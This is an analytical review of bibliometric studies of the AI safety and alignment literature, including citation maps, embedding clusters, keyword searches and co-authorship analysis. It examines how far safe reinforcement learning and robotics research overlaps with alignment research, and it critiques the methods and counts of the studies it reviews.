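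The new method groups articles that cite each other and also use similar words in their titles and abstracts. It yields nearly 92,000 clusters, which ETO warns do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones. The new clusters should have more coherent subjects, but they are weaker evidence about citation. If safe reinforcement learning and alignment now appear close together on the map, their shared vocabulary could be the reason. The positions of the dots are also approximate, because the algorithm flattens thousands of dimensions into two. ETO also cautions in its guide to the map that the clusters are a snapshot and can't show how a field has split or merged over time.

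Even so, the rebuilt map contains a cluster that the 2022 search could not have found. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists "Security and Safety of Language Models" among the 50 fastest-growing clusters on the whole map. ETO was looking for clusters that combine AI with cybersecurity, so the result doesn't show how this one relates to robotics, but it does suggest that much new writing on AI safety is about language models. Repeating Toner and Acharya's search on the current map could show whether research on learning from human feedback has also moved from robotics to language models.

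## Alignment writing on arXiv and the Alignment Forum

CSET's maps cover little of what alignment researchers write on forums. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected both papers and forum posts and used an algorithm to divide them into five subfields. They wanted to help newcomers find their way around alignment and did not examine how far the field is from robotics. But one of the subfields contains a lot of robot-learning research, and the way that research entered the collection shows how much the boundary of alignment depends on who compiles the list.

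### What went into the collection

The Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, supplied 2,138 posts. The rest were 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 707 arXiv papers, 582 public wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports from outside arXiv, and 23 books. Of the 1,326 blog and website items, 479 came from the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and 10 came from DeepMind's safety blog.

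Kirchner and colleagues analysed only the forum posts and the arXiv papers, the two largest sources in a consistent format. They thought this left out little, because authors often cross-post or announce their blog posts and reports on the forum.

The arXiv papers came from hand-compiled bibliographies. The main one, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), contains about 930 works on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. Riedel and Deibel include a paper only if concern about transformative AI prompted it, and exclude any paper that its authors would probably have written anyway. They adopted this rule because there are "far too many papers that are merely relevant to safety". They generally leave out articles on the safety of autonomous vehicles and include articles on the foundations of decision theory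 for advanced AI.

Almost all safe reinforcement learning and control research would fail this test. Engineers would want a legged robot to learn to walk without falling even if nobody worried about advanced AI. Similarly, *TAI safety research*, a labelled dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, classifies a reinforcement learning paper on simulated control tasks as "not TAI safety research", although the paper's abstract reports robustness to noisy observations.

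The test is also hard to apply. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the compilers called some papers by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" and expected a later review to drop them because the work's motivation was too near-term. Two years later, Hendrycks was the second most prolific author in one of the five subfields that Kirchner and colleagues identified.

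Kirchner's team also added to the alignment set papers from two other bibliographies, papers mentioned in a popular alignment newsletter, and papers they had come across themselves. They used citations only to build a comparison set of 1,679 arXiv papers that alignment papers cite but are not in the alignment set themselves.

### From titles and abstracts to clusters

Kirchner and colleagues used a language model called SPECTER to turn each text into a vector of 768 numbers, with texts on similar subjects placed close together. SPECTER takes a title and an abstract as input. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. Because the opening of a post rarely reads like an abstract, the difference between the map's forum and arXiv regions could come partly from prose style.

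SPECTER was also trained on citations, to place a scientific paper near the papers it cites. Its vectors therefore reflect citation habits across science as a whole, but only weakly, because its input doesn't include the reference lists of the papers it places.

The team then grouped the texts using k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centre points and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats the assigning and moving until little changes. The team chose five clusters after plotting how the fit improved as the number of clusters rose, and they acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective.

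The method assigns every text to one of five clusters, even if it fits none of them well. A group of 40 papers on safe reinforcement learning, in a collection of about 3,000 texts, would have almost no chance of forming its own cluster.

| Cluster | Items | Most prolific authors, with number of items | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29) | arXiv |
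| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |

Agent alignment covers systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement. Tool alignment covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as large language models. Alignment foundations covers conceptual and mathematical work, and value alignment covers working out what people prefer and stopping AI systems from acting against it. Kirchner and colleagues chose these names after looking at the leading authors, then checked them against the most common words in each cluster. The clusters add up to 3,201 items, 356 more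 than the forum posts and arXiv papers in their list of sources, and Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The forum and arXiv differ in authorship as well as subject. Forum posts usually have one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers have more than 60 authors. Output is also more concentrated in alignment foundations, where a few people write a disproportionate share of the items. Only six authors in the whole collection have more than 60 items. Five of them post regularly on the forum, and the sixth is Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning.

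### Robotics inside alignment

No cluster is devoted to safe reinforcement learning, control or robotics, but robotics does appear in the agent alignment cluster. That cluster's three most prolific authors, Levine, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, all work on how robots learn or how they interact with people. The fourth is Stuart Russell, with 23 items. Abbeel and Russell each co-wrote one of the most cited works in CSET's reward-learning clusters. So a method based on citations and a method based on words both place some of the same people where alignment and robotics meet.

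Frequent words in the cluster include "robot", "demonstration", "trajectory", "imitation learning", "planning", "control" and "exploration". "Constraint", "cost" and "stability", which one would expect from safe reinforcement learning and control theory, are not among them. "Control" on its own is weak evidence of control theory, since alignment researchers also use the word for keeping an AI system in check. The cluster looks like reward learning for robots, with at most a small amount of work on keeping machines within safe limits.

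The collection contains 55 papers by one robot-learning researcher, which is odd because it grew out of a bibliography with such a strict test of motive. One possible reason is that Riedel and Deibel linked papers to safety organisations when an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or thanked it for funding. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell founded, was among the largest sources of technical papers in their database. Another possible reason is that the database file also contains papers that Riedel and Deibel imported from other reading lists and then tagged "NotSafety". Kirchner and colleagues report removing papers that were not about alignment, but do not describe how they identified them.

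If either explanation is right, some of the robotics papers are in the cluster because of institutional ties, and the cluster exaggerates how much alignment researchers work on robots. The connection is still real, since the people concerned have worked in both communities. The cluster also contains the 22 items by Stuart Armstrong, who mostly writes theory on the forum. His items are close to the robot papers in vocabulary, but Kirchner's team warn that closeness within a cluster "does not imply similarity in methodology or underlying research agenda".

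### What the classifier shows about the border

Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept growing. They suspected that their 2020 bibliography had missed newer work, so they trained a classifier to find it. The classifier, a logistic regression, used each text's vector to give it a score from 0 to 100%. They trained it on 80% of the alignment and comparison papers and tested it on the remaining 20%.

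The classifier's test AUC (area under the curve) was 0.75. If you pick one alignment paper and one comparison paper at random, the classifier gives the alignment paper the higher score three times out of four. Random guessing would do so half the time. Kirchner's team call this good performance, and it may be for a filter whose results a person checks. But it shows only a modest difference between the titles and abstracts of alignment papers and those of the AI papers they cite. Some of the errors may come from the labels, because an alignment paper missing from the bibliographies would count as ordinary AI research.

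The classifier also accepted posts from the Alignment Forum, though it had seen none in training. This suggests that the forum and alignment's arXiv papers share a subject despite their different styles. The classifier rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics too, but those are easy to reject. A test on 1,000 papers about robotics or safe reinforcement learning would have shown much more about where alignment research ends.

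The team then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added the 4,621 that scored above 75%, more than six times the original 707. With these papers included, alignment research on arXiv grew as fast as the forum. The team chose the cut-off by looking at the forum posts' scores and at individual papers. They reported no error rate for the added papers, and with a classifier of this quality it could be high. As an invented example, if 3,000 of 40,000 papers were really about alignment, and the cut-off let through 30% of those and 8% of the others, it would add 900 alignment papers and 2,960 others, so about three-quarters of the additions would be wrong. The true figure would be lower if ordinary AI papers are easier to reject than the papers alignment researchers cite, which they may be.

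Robotics papers were unlikely to be included at this step. arXiv has separate sections for robotics and for systems and control, and papers in those sections were scored only if they were also listed under artificial intelligence.

The study's comparison set lists works from outside alignment that alignment papers cite. It may be the most useful part of the study for measuring the distance between the fields, although nobody has used it that way. Sorting its 1,679 papers by arXiv section would show how many belong to robotics or control. The count would be incomplete because the set omits control research published only in journals. The set also probably covers only part of what alignment researchers cite, even allowing for works that many papers cite, because it has fewer than two and a half papers for each alignment paper, and machine-learning papers often list dozens of references.

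### Why citations to forum posts are hard to count

Kirchner's collection includes the Alignment Forum but has no counts of citations to or from it. Both kinds of citation are difficult to count in scholarly databases.

Most forum posts are unlikely to have their own records in Scopus, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, which are built around papers. A post normally has no journal, conference proceedings or digital object identifier, the permanent code databases use to identify a publication. Google Scholar is more open because it searches the web, but its coverage of forum posts may still be thin. *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, a late-2022 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google Scholar listed only about 48 links from that sister site, which has many thousands of posts.

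The obstacle to getting posts into Google Scholar seems to be small and technical. *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a LessWrong post, argues that neither site makes it easy to cite a post in an academic paper. In reply, the owner of gwern.net lists a few hidden page tags, giving the title, author and date, that got his own essays into Google Scholar. Some authors avoid the problem by putting a version of their post on arXiv, where it can collect citations like any other preprint, but citations are then split between the two versions.

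Forum posts usually link to papers in the middle of a sentence and have no reference list for a database to read. Counting how often forum writers cite robotics research would therefore require extracting the links from the posts.

References from papers to posts are easier to find because databases keep the reference lists of the papers they index. The London School of Economics (LSE, 2017) searched Scopus for references to its own blogs and found more than 800 journal articles or books that cited them, a number that was rising every year. No published study appears to have done the same for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

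The reference list of Kirchner and colleagues shows a problem such a study would face. A search for the two sites' web addresses finds five posts but misses three others, by Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, because the list credits them to "Alignment Forum" and gives no address. It also misses a well-known dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, for which the list gives only a title and a year. If other authors cite posts as inconsistently, a search by address alone would miss a large share of the citations.

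Leaving out the forum also tends to make alignment research look closer to robotics than the whole literature is. The three clusters that appear mostly on the forum hold 2,041 of the 3,201 items (64%), and none of them is close to robotics in subject. A citation study limited to indexed papers would lose most of those items but keep most of agent alignment, where the roboticists are.

### Three newer collections

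Later researchers have built alignment corpora in other ways. Some include only peer-reviewed work, as *AI Safety for Everyone* does, and one co-authorship study starts from a hand-picked canon of 200 papers. Three collections from 2026 start from a list of papers, keywords, or citations to a few famous works, and each treats robotics differently.

One is a database of AI safety papers written since 2020, which a LessWrong user built with Anthropic's language model Claude. The user started with about 350 papers, found by asking Claude and from existing lists. The user then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all, and had Claude read, summarise and tag the roughly 3,000 that it confidently considered AI safety research. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. Its creator acknowledges that it is biased towards the starting papers and under-represents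 blog posts and anything else outside arXiv.

Robotics papers could enter this database, since neither rule excludes a field or a venue. But the three-citation rule selects papers that already cite alignment research. A safe reinforcement learning paper that cites *Concrete Problems* and nothing else from the list is excluded. If a robotics paper passes the citation rule, Claude must also classify it as AI safety. If safe reinforcement learning were rare in the database, that would be some evidence of separation. But counting citations only within the database would make safe reinforcement learning and alignment seem closer than they are, because the citation rule has already removed the papers with few links. The roughly 5,000 papers that passed the citation rule but not Claude's classification would be worth examining, because they cite AI safety research without clearly belonging to it.

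In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) took papers from 2022 to August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics, and kept those that matched at least two of seven keywords or word stems: "align", "value", "moral", "feedback", "reinforc", "prefer" and "sociotech". This left 1,089 of about 34,000 abstracts. They used an algorithm to sort these into topics and removed ten topics that seemed to be about something else, which left 790 abstracts. Three student annotators read these abstracts and their titles and judged 497 papers to be about alignment, 206 of them purely technical and 291 with a social side.

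The keywords alone would have admitted plenty of robotics. An abstract on safe reinforcement learning that mentions a "value function" matches twice, and so does one on "reinforcement learning" for "feedback" control. The venue keeps such papers out, because roboticists and control engineers seldom publish in computational linguistics. The few papers that might have come close mostly met the next filter. One of the ten topics removed was "Agents, environments, and sequential decision-making", with 27 papers, and Dönmez and Falenska removed it as a whole, before the annotators had read any of the papers one by one. (Their appendix gives 373 as the number of papers removed with the ten topics, but the topic sizes it lists add up to 298, which fits the 790 that remained.)

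Even within one discipline, people needed training to agree on what counts as alignment. In a first round of 50 papers, the annotators' average agreement on whether a paper was about alignment was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.80 in the second round.

Shared vocabulary in this corpus can also mislead comparisons between fields. Dönmez and Falenska group 32 papers under the heading of alignment as "safety constraints". These papers are about language models that should refuse harmful requests even when users try to trick them, whereas in safe reinforcement learning the phrase refers to limits on things like collisions.

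In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built the last collection from citations to four papers, to study what alignment researchers mean by human values. The four seeds were *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) and three later papers on training language models with human feedback, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Using Semantic Scholar, they found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds and deal with "value alignment". They ranked these by number of citations, discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94 to read closely.

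Robotics papers could enter the sample by citing the 2017 paper, which reports training simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short video clips. A paper on teaching a robot arm from such choices would very likely cite it. The robot-arm paper would also need the phrase "value alignment", and many roboticists would write "preference learning" or "reward learning" instead. If the phrase appeared only once, in the introduction, Smart and colleagues would have discarded the paper. Ranking by citations also favours research on language models, because many more people now work on them.

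They found that 87% of the 94 papers use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values. Reinforcement learning also maximises a quantity, so at this level the two fields share the same mathematics. But this is weak evidence that separate fields are converging, because all four seeds concern learning from human feedback, and Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is built into that method.

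Their clearest omission is a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, which they call influential for presenting value alignment as a cooperative process of maximising reward. Dragan, Abbeel and Russell are among the leading authors in Kirchner's agent alignment cluster. The paper is older than all four seeds, so a search for papers citing them could not find it. Searching the seeds' own references would have found it, because the 2017 paper cites it.

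## Keyword searches and a systematic review of indexed papers

Kirchner and colleagues started from bibliographies that alignment researchers had compiled. A keyword search of a database requires no such list, so it can find a control engineer's paper that uses the right words even if the engineer has never heard of the Alignment Forum. Three studies have mapped AI safety with keyword searches.

*AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched separately for eleven topics, including safe exploration and value alignment. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched for two phrases, "AI safety" and "safe AI". *AI Safety for Everyone*, a systematic review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, used much broader search terms and then screened the results against fixed rules.

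| | Topic searches (2020) | Phrase search (2025) | Systematic review (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | Scopus | Scopus, Web of Science |
| Papers from | 1985 to 2019 | 1995 to June 2025 | Up to 1 November 2023 |
| Search terms | Thirteen strings, one or two per topic and one general | "AI safety" or "safe AI" | AI terms plus words beginning with safe-, robust- or align- |
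| Where the terms must appear | Any field, except for the privacy string | Title, abstract or keywords | Title, abstract or author keywords |
| Papers analysed | Over 3,000 | 608 | 383 |

### Safe exploration and value alignment before 2020

Juric and colleagues, at the University of Zagreb, adjusted each search string on Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, then ran the same strings on the other two databases. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the searches missed, and a very narrow string can reach it while missing most of a literature. The team also dropped verifiability, the topic nearest to control theory's proofs, because they found no string that returned a high enough share of relevant papers.

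They sorted the technical topics by a scheme from DeepMind's safety researchers. Specification covers defining a system's purpose, robustness covers withstanding disturbances, and assurance covers monitoring and controlling a system in operation. The scheme puts value alignment under specification and safe exploration under robustness, so the two were in different categories before the search began.

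Both were small topics that were growing strongly. Interpretability drove most of the field's growth. Juric and colleagues attribute the growth of the stronger topics mainly to near-term applications, such as robotics. They describe value alignment as the most important subfield in the long term and say it is in "sudden growth from relative obscurity". Interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system) and reward hacking attracted less attention. They suggest that these counts may be lower because some organisations chose not to publish, and mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided to keep most of its work private.

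The search strings affect these results. The safe exploration search requires both "AI" and "safe exploration", so it misses papers on safe reinforcement learning that never use the abbreviation "AI". The value alignment search requires "artificial", "ethics", and either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", so it would miss a technical paper on how a robot learns its owner's preferences unless the paper contained the word "ethics". The extra terms probably excluded some irrelevant papers, but they also skewed the value alignment results towards moral philosophy and away from the engineering papers that might overlap with safe exploration.

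Even perfect search strings would not have shown who cites whom, because the study counts the papers that match each string in each year. If one string finds 60 papers and the other finds 80, these could be 140 different papers by researchers who don't know each other's work, or 80 papers of which 60 deal with both topics. Scopus also normally includes reference lists when a user searches all fields, so a paper can match "safe exploration" merely because it cites a work with that phrase in the title. The counts therefore include some matches that come from citations, but nobody can separate these from the papers that are about the topic.

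The study itself contains a small example of the problem. For safe exploration, Juric and colleagues recommend work on detecting and overriding an agent's action when it seems too dangerous, which a control engineer would recognise as a safety filter. In that passage they cite a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence for the idea and *Concrete Problems* for the need, but no control-theory source, though elsewhere they list a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning by García and Fernández. This is only one paper, but it shows how an idea can reach readers through alignment writing without its engineering name.

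In their list of journals, the five with the most technical papers, led by *Expert Systems with Applications* with 249, all cover computing in general, and none specialises in robotics or control. But interpretability papers probably dominate the list, so we can learn little from it about where researchers published on safe exploration.

### One phrase in Scopus, 1995 to 2025

Azmi and colleagues, mainly at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, published their study in a journal of Universiti Teknologi MARA. The oldest of their 608 documents is a 1995 article from an engineering journal, "Safe AI—is this possible?", and the next dates from 2011. Only 74 appeared before 2020, followed by 38 in 2020, 198 in 2024 and 120 in the first half of 2025. Documents from 2021 to June 2025 make up 81.58% of the total, the share Azmi and colleagues give for the last five years.

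It is slightly unclear how they chose the 608 publications. At one point they write that they selected the "most cited" ones, but the steps they list only remove duplicates and unsuitable documents. If they selected by citations, the real growth was steeper, because recent papers have had little time to be cited.

Azmi and colleagues mapped keywords that occurred at least five times, using VOSviewer, a program that links two terms when they occur in the same document. Ethics, AI governance and responsible AI form one group. Cybersecurity, adversarial attacks and robustness represent the technical side, and existential risk, superintelligence and value alignment have strong links with one another. They name reinforcement learning among the technical areas, alongside adversarial robustness. Value alignment is therefore linked to superintelligence, much as *Concrete Problems* was placed with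 the futurists on CSET's citation map, although one map is based on keywords and the other on citations.

Reinforcement learning is the third most frequent keyword, with 66 occurrences, or 10.86% of the documents. It is in effect the most common specific subject in the corpus, because the two keywords ahead of it, "AI safety" (223) and "artificial intelligence" (166), are almost the search terms themselves. Its true share may be higher, because the list counts "reinforcement learnings" separately, with 38 occurrences. The share stays at about 11% if those 38 documents also carry the singular keyword, and rises to 17% (104 documents) if none do. Azmi and colleagues call these author keywords, but the list includes "article" and "human", which look like labels added by a database's indexers. Some links on the map may therefore join terms that the papers' authors never chose.

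The keyword "reinforcement learning" could appear on a paper about robots that must avoid collisions, training a chatbot with human feedback, or the theory of reward hacking, so its high rank does not mean that safe reinforcement learning also ranks high. Neither "control" nor "robotics" is among the 20 most frequent keywords.

Scopus also classes 163 of the 608 documents (27%) under engineering. Azmi and colleagues report 14.44%, because they divide by the number of subject labels and a document can have several. None of the 17 most active outlets is dedicated to robotics or control, but the 20 most cited papers include one from the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation, on generating traffic scenarios, and one from a social robotics journal, on how a robot's appearance affects people's judgement of its decisions. Another reviews battery management in electric aircraft.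 It evidently contains one of the two phrases, but that hardly places it in the same research community as papers about superintelligence.

Azmi and colleagues also write that technical works are heavily cited within technical clusters, while governance studies form fairly isolated clusters with less than 10% cross-referencing. They give thresholds for their keyword and co-authorship maps but none for a citation map, and do not explain how they calculated the percentage. They also report two citation totals, 3,971 and 6,071, and only the first fits their average of 6.53 citations per paper. The claim is about governance and technical work, so it would not be evidence about robotics even if it were sound.

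### A systematic review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh required each paper to match at least one term from each of three sets. The first set covers AI and types of machine learning, including reinforcement learning. The second covers any word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The third covers the stages of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, but it includes words as common as "model", "system" and "data", so it probably excluded few papers. The search returned 2,666 papers, which is surprisingly few because "robust" and "machine learning" appear together in a great many abstracts. The review's stated rules do not explain the low number.

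They added 117 papers by snowballing, which means following citations outwards from a set of starting works, in this case 11. These include *Concrete Problems*, Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, and the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that fell outside Smart and colleagues' search. After screening titles and abstracts, then full texts, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

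They excluded a paper if its main focus was not AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its contribution was too specific to one application. The second rule resembles Riedel and Deibel's test of motive but is much easier to pass, because wanting to keep a robot from falling is enough. The first and third rules work against robotics and control papers. A paper with a proof about an ordinary controller fails the first, and a paper on a braking system for a single type of truck probably fails the third.

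The review's map links terms that appear in the same title or abstract. A term counts once per paper, however often the authors repeat it, and needs at least ten papers to qualify. Four clusters result:

- The largest concerns people and society, including trust, accountability and safety assurance.
- Another covers safe reinforcement learning, mostly in uncertain environments.
- A cluster on supervised learning deals mostly with classification and with coping with noisy data.
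- The last covers adversarial attacks and defences.

Much of the work in the reinforcement learning cluster uses simulations, but a considerable part concerns non-linear systems and optimal control. Its typical subjects are stability, convergence, sample efficiency and constraint satisfaction. Safe reinforcement learning and control theory therefore form a single area on this map, while value alignment has no cluster of its own.

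Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the type of risk they address, this time by reading them. Of the eight types, noise and outliers are the most common, "lack of control enforcement" is fourth and unsafe exploration is fifth. Undesirable behaviour, which includes resistance to correction and existential risk, is the rarest. "Control" has its alignment meaning here, because lack of control enforcement includes systems whose goals differ from what people want. The two papers representing that type are OpenAI's work on training language models to follow instructions and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, which is among the most cited works in CSET's robot-learning clusters.

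Sorting the papers by method also brings the fields together in one category, agent simulations, which contains papers on constrained Markov decision processes alongside papers on reward learning and human feedback. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that earlier work in this category was done mainly for technical reasons and that recent studies explicitly address value alignment. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to describing convergence between safe reinforcement learning and alignment, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh base it on their impression from reading the papers and give no counts for the two periods. They also found relatively little real-world testing of physical systems. Their examples include a robot arm that has to touch objects safely and robots that work beside people.

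### The argument from vocabulary

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use these results to dispute the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They argue that earlier attempts to connect safety concerns drew too sharp a line between near-term and long-term problems. In their view, the papers share vocabulary and technical problems, particularly in reinforcement learning, where concepts such as corrigibility (how readily a system accepts correction) and adversarial robustness matter over several time horizons. They also see the concerns of traditional engineering in all four clusters. The reinforcement learning cluster, for instance, "directly mirrors the principles of control theory and systems engineering". They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety fields, and that researchers who do not share the worry about extinction belong in it.

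According to Kasirzadeh's (2025) summary in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, about two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test concrete ways of reducing risk, and very few deal explicitly with extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's selection method partly explains this result. They searched journals and conference proceedings for words common in engineering, such as "robust". They left out the forums and included preprints only when snowballing led to them, and they acknowledge that this excludes a significant part of the field. The small share of papers on extinction therefore applies to peer-reviewed work, and the forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected would look very different.

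Whether the engineering work and the long-term work share a problem or only vocabulary depends on whether present methods will extend to much more capable systems. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that they will not, and replies that aircraft safety also developed step by step, through decades of learning from failures. Someone who expects a superhuman system to defeat safeguards that worked on weaker ones would reject that comparison, because aircraft do not try to evade inspection. They would consider constraining a robot's speed and constraining a superhuman system's behaviour different problems, even though the constraints have the same mathematical form.

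Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also made the comparison with control theory themselves, noting that the papers pursue similar goals, such as stability and satisfying constraints. They did not count how often papers in one cluster cite those in another, or how many cite control theory.

### How far shared words show contact

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, and reports that terms and subjects often don't match in this literature. "Robust", for instance, can describe a controller that stays stable when its model of a machine is slightly wrong, a classifier that tolerates mislabelled data, or a language model that resists manipulation.

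One shared phrase can pull two groups together on a term map even if they never cite each other. Suppose 100 papers in a corpus of 1,000 use the phrase "safe exploration". Control engineers wrote 50 of them, all of which also use "stability", and alignment researchers wrote the other 50, all of which also use "oversight". Neither word appears in any other paper, and neither group has ever cited the other. By chance, "stability" and "safe exploration" would be expected to occur together in 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 papers, but they do so in 50, ten times as many. The same is true of "oversight" and "safe exploration". Mapping software would draw both words close to "safe exploration", and might well put all three in one cluster. The only sign of the separation would be the missing line between "stability" and "oversight", which a reader is unlikely to notice.

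More elaborate keyword measures have the same weakness. *Human-Centered AI and Autonomy in Robotics* places each research theme on a diagram by its density (how strongly its keywords link to one another) and its centrality (how strongly they link to other themes). A theme on safe learning could score high on centrality because engineers and alignment researchers both use its keywords, even if the two groups had no contact.

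A robotics paper that uses alignment's own terms, such as "corrigibility" or "wireheading" (an agent's tampering with its own reward), has probably drawn on alignment writing, directly or indirectly. "Safe exploration" is much weaker evidence of influence from alignment research because the topic already had a survey in 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems*, so an author could have learned of it inside or outside alignment research. Counting alignment's own terms in control and robotics papers would give some evidence of influence, but it would miss ideas that authors had borrowed and renamed.

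A shared word can also help create contact. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) describes safety as a boundary object, a concept that lets different groups work together while each understands it in its own way. That is a plausible reason for engineers and alignment researchers to meet at the same workshop, but they could also use the word for years without adopting each other's ideas. This gap between vocabulary and engagement appears in the larger corpus that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, where safety and ethics papers share many topics but a language model classed 95.4% of them as not engaging with the other field.

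### What changed after 2020

Juric and colleagues' general search in 2020 and Azmi and colleagues' search in 2025 both looked for "AI safety" or "safe AI". But the first covered all fields and the second only titles, abstracts and keywords, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth. Only the 2025 study's yearly counts do. They rise from 31 documents in 2019 to 198 in 2024, so authors were using the phrases far more often.

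Part of that rise may be relabelling. If two papers on reinforcement learning with a cost limit, one from 2018 and one from 2024, differed only in that the second listed "AI safety" as a keyword, Azmi and colleagues would count only the second. Its author might have added the keyword after starting to read AI safety work, or only because the term had become fashionable.

The phrase search also misses much relevant work. Azmi and colleagues' corpus contains 290 documents published by the end of 2023, while Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected 383 papers by November of that year. Even if all 290 were among the 383, the phrase search would miss 93 of the review's papers, about a quarter. Some of these will come from Web of Science or preprints, which Azmi and colleagues did not search. Others probably deal with safety without using either phrase, as many safe reinforcement learning papers do.

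The keyword lists are not a fair basis for concluding that reinforcement learning became more important. It ranks third in 2025 and is not among the 11 most frequent tools and techniques that Juric and colleagues list for 2020, but their corpus includes any paper that contains both "machine learning" and "explainable", and the last entry on their list has 636 occurrences. Reinforcement learning could have appeared as a keyword 600 times, nine times as often as in the 2025 corpus, and still have missed the list.

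The arrival of language models is more plausibly a real change. ChatGPT is one of the main nodes on Azmi and colleagues' keyword map, and "language model" is their fifth most frequent keyword. Much of the growth since 2020 may therefore come from work on chatbots, and the literature labelled AI safety could have grown sixfold without any more roboticists contributing to it.

Neither search shows whether safe exploration kept growing after 2019, because Azmi and colleagues did not search for it separately. Anyone with access to Scopus could run Juric and colleagues' search string for the missing years. Scopus can also search reference lists, as the LSE did to count citations to its blogs, so the same person could check how many of the papers cite a work with "value alignment" in its title. This would be a crude measure of how often safe exploration papers cite alignment work, and none of the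 three studies includes it.

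## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics, and why robotics is missing

Keyword maps show which researchers use the same words, while co-authorship shows which of them have worked together. Nobody appears to have published a co-authorship study of robotics safety and alignment. The nearest substitute is Roytburg and Miller's comparison of AI safety with AI ethics, a field that studies bias, surveillance and other harms that AI systems already cause. Some ethics researchers say that safety's concern with extinction diverts money and attention from those harms, while some engineers find ethicists' recommendations too vague to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller's method of measuring the distance between the two fields matters here because anyone could apply it to alignment and robotics, though it would have the same weaknesses there.

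### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller collected every paper published in twelve venues between 2020 and 2025, except the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which the databases did not yet list. They left out preprints, partly because many would duplicate conference papers.

They then compiled 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms from surveys of the two fields and kept every paper that matched at least one. On 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety terms matched 91% of the safety papers and the ethics terms matched 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to classify each match as mainly about safety or ethics from its title and abstract. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions, and each agreed with the model almost perfectly (0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

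| Venues | Papers collected | After the keyword search | After the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS) | 48,122 | 4,054 | 2,825 |
| Computational linguistics (five venues) | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
| AI ethics (AIES, FAccT) | 1,473 | 1,403 | 1,349 |
| Secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML) | 130 | 115 | 112 |
| Total | 102,329 | 11,746 | 6,442 |

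(Roytburg and Miller give 11,831 as the middle total, but their own venue counts add up to 11,746.)

Two conferences devoted to ethics supply more than a fifth of the papers in the final collection. AI safety has no conference of that size, and its workshops and forums are mostly outside the collection. The choice of venues may therefore explain some of the separation between the groups, since people who publish at the same conference are more likely to write together.

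### How authors get their labels

The language model removed irrelevant papers, and keywords determine how the rest are labelled. A paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by its total number of safety and ethics matches. An abstract with "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "gender bias" scores two-thirds. The 2,874 papers that score 1 are labelled safety, the 2,959 that score 0 are labelled ethics, and the 609 in between are labelled mixed.

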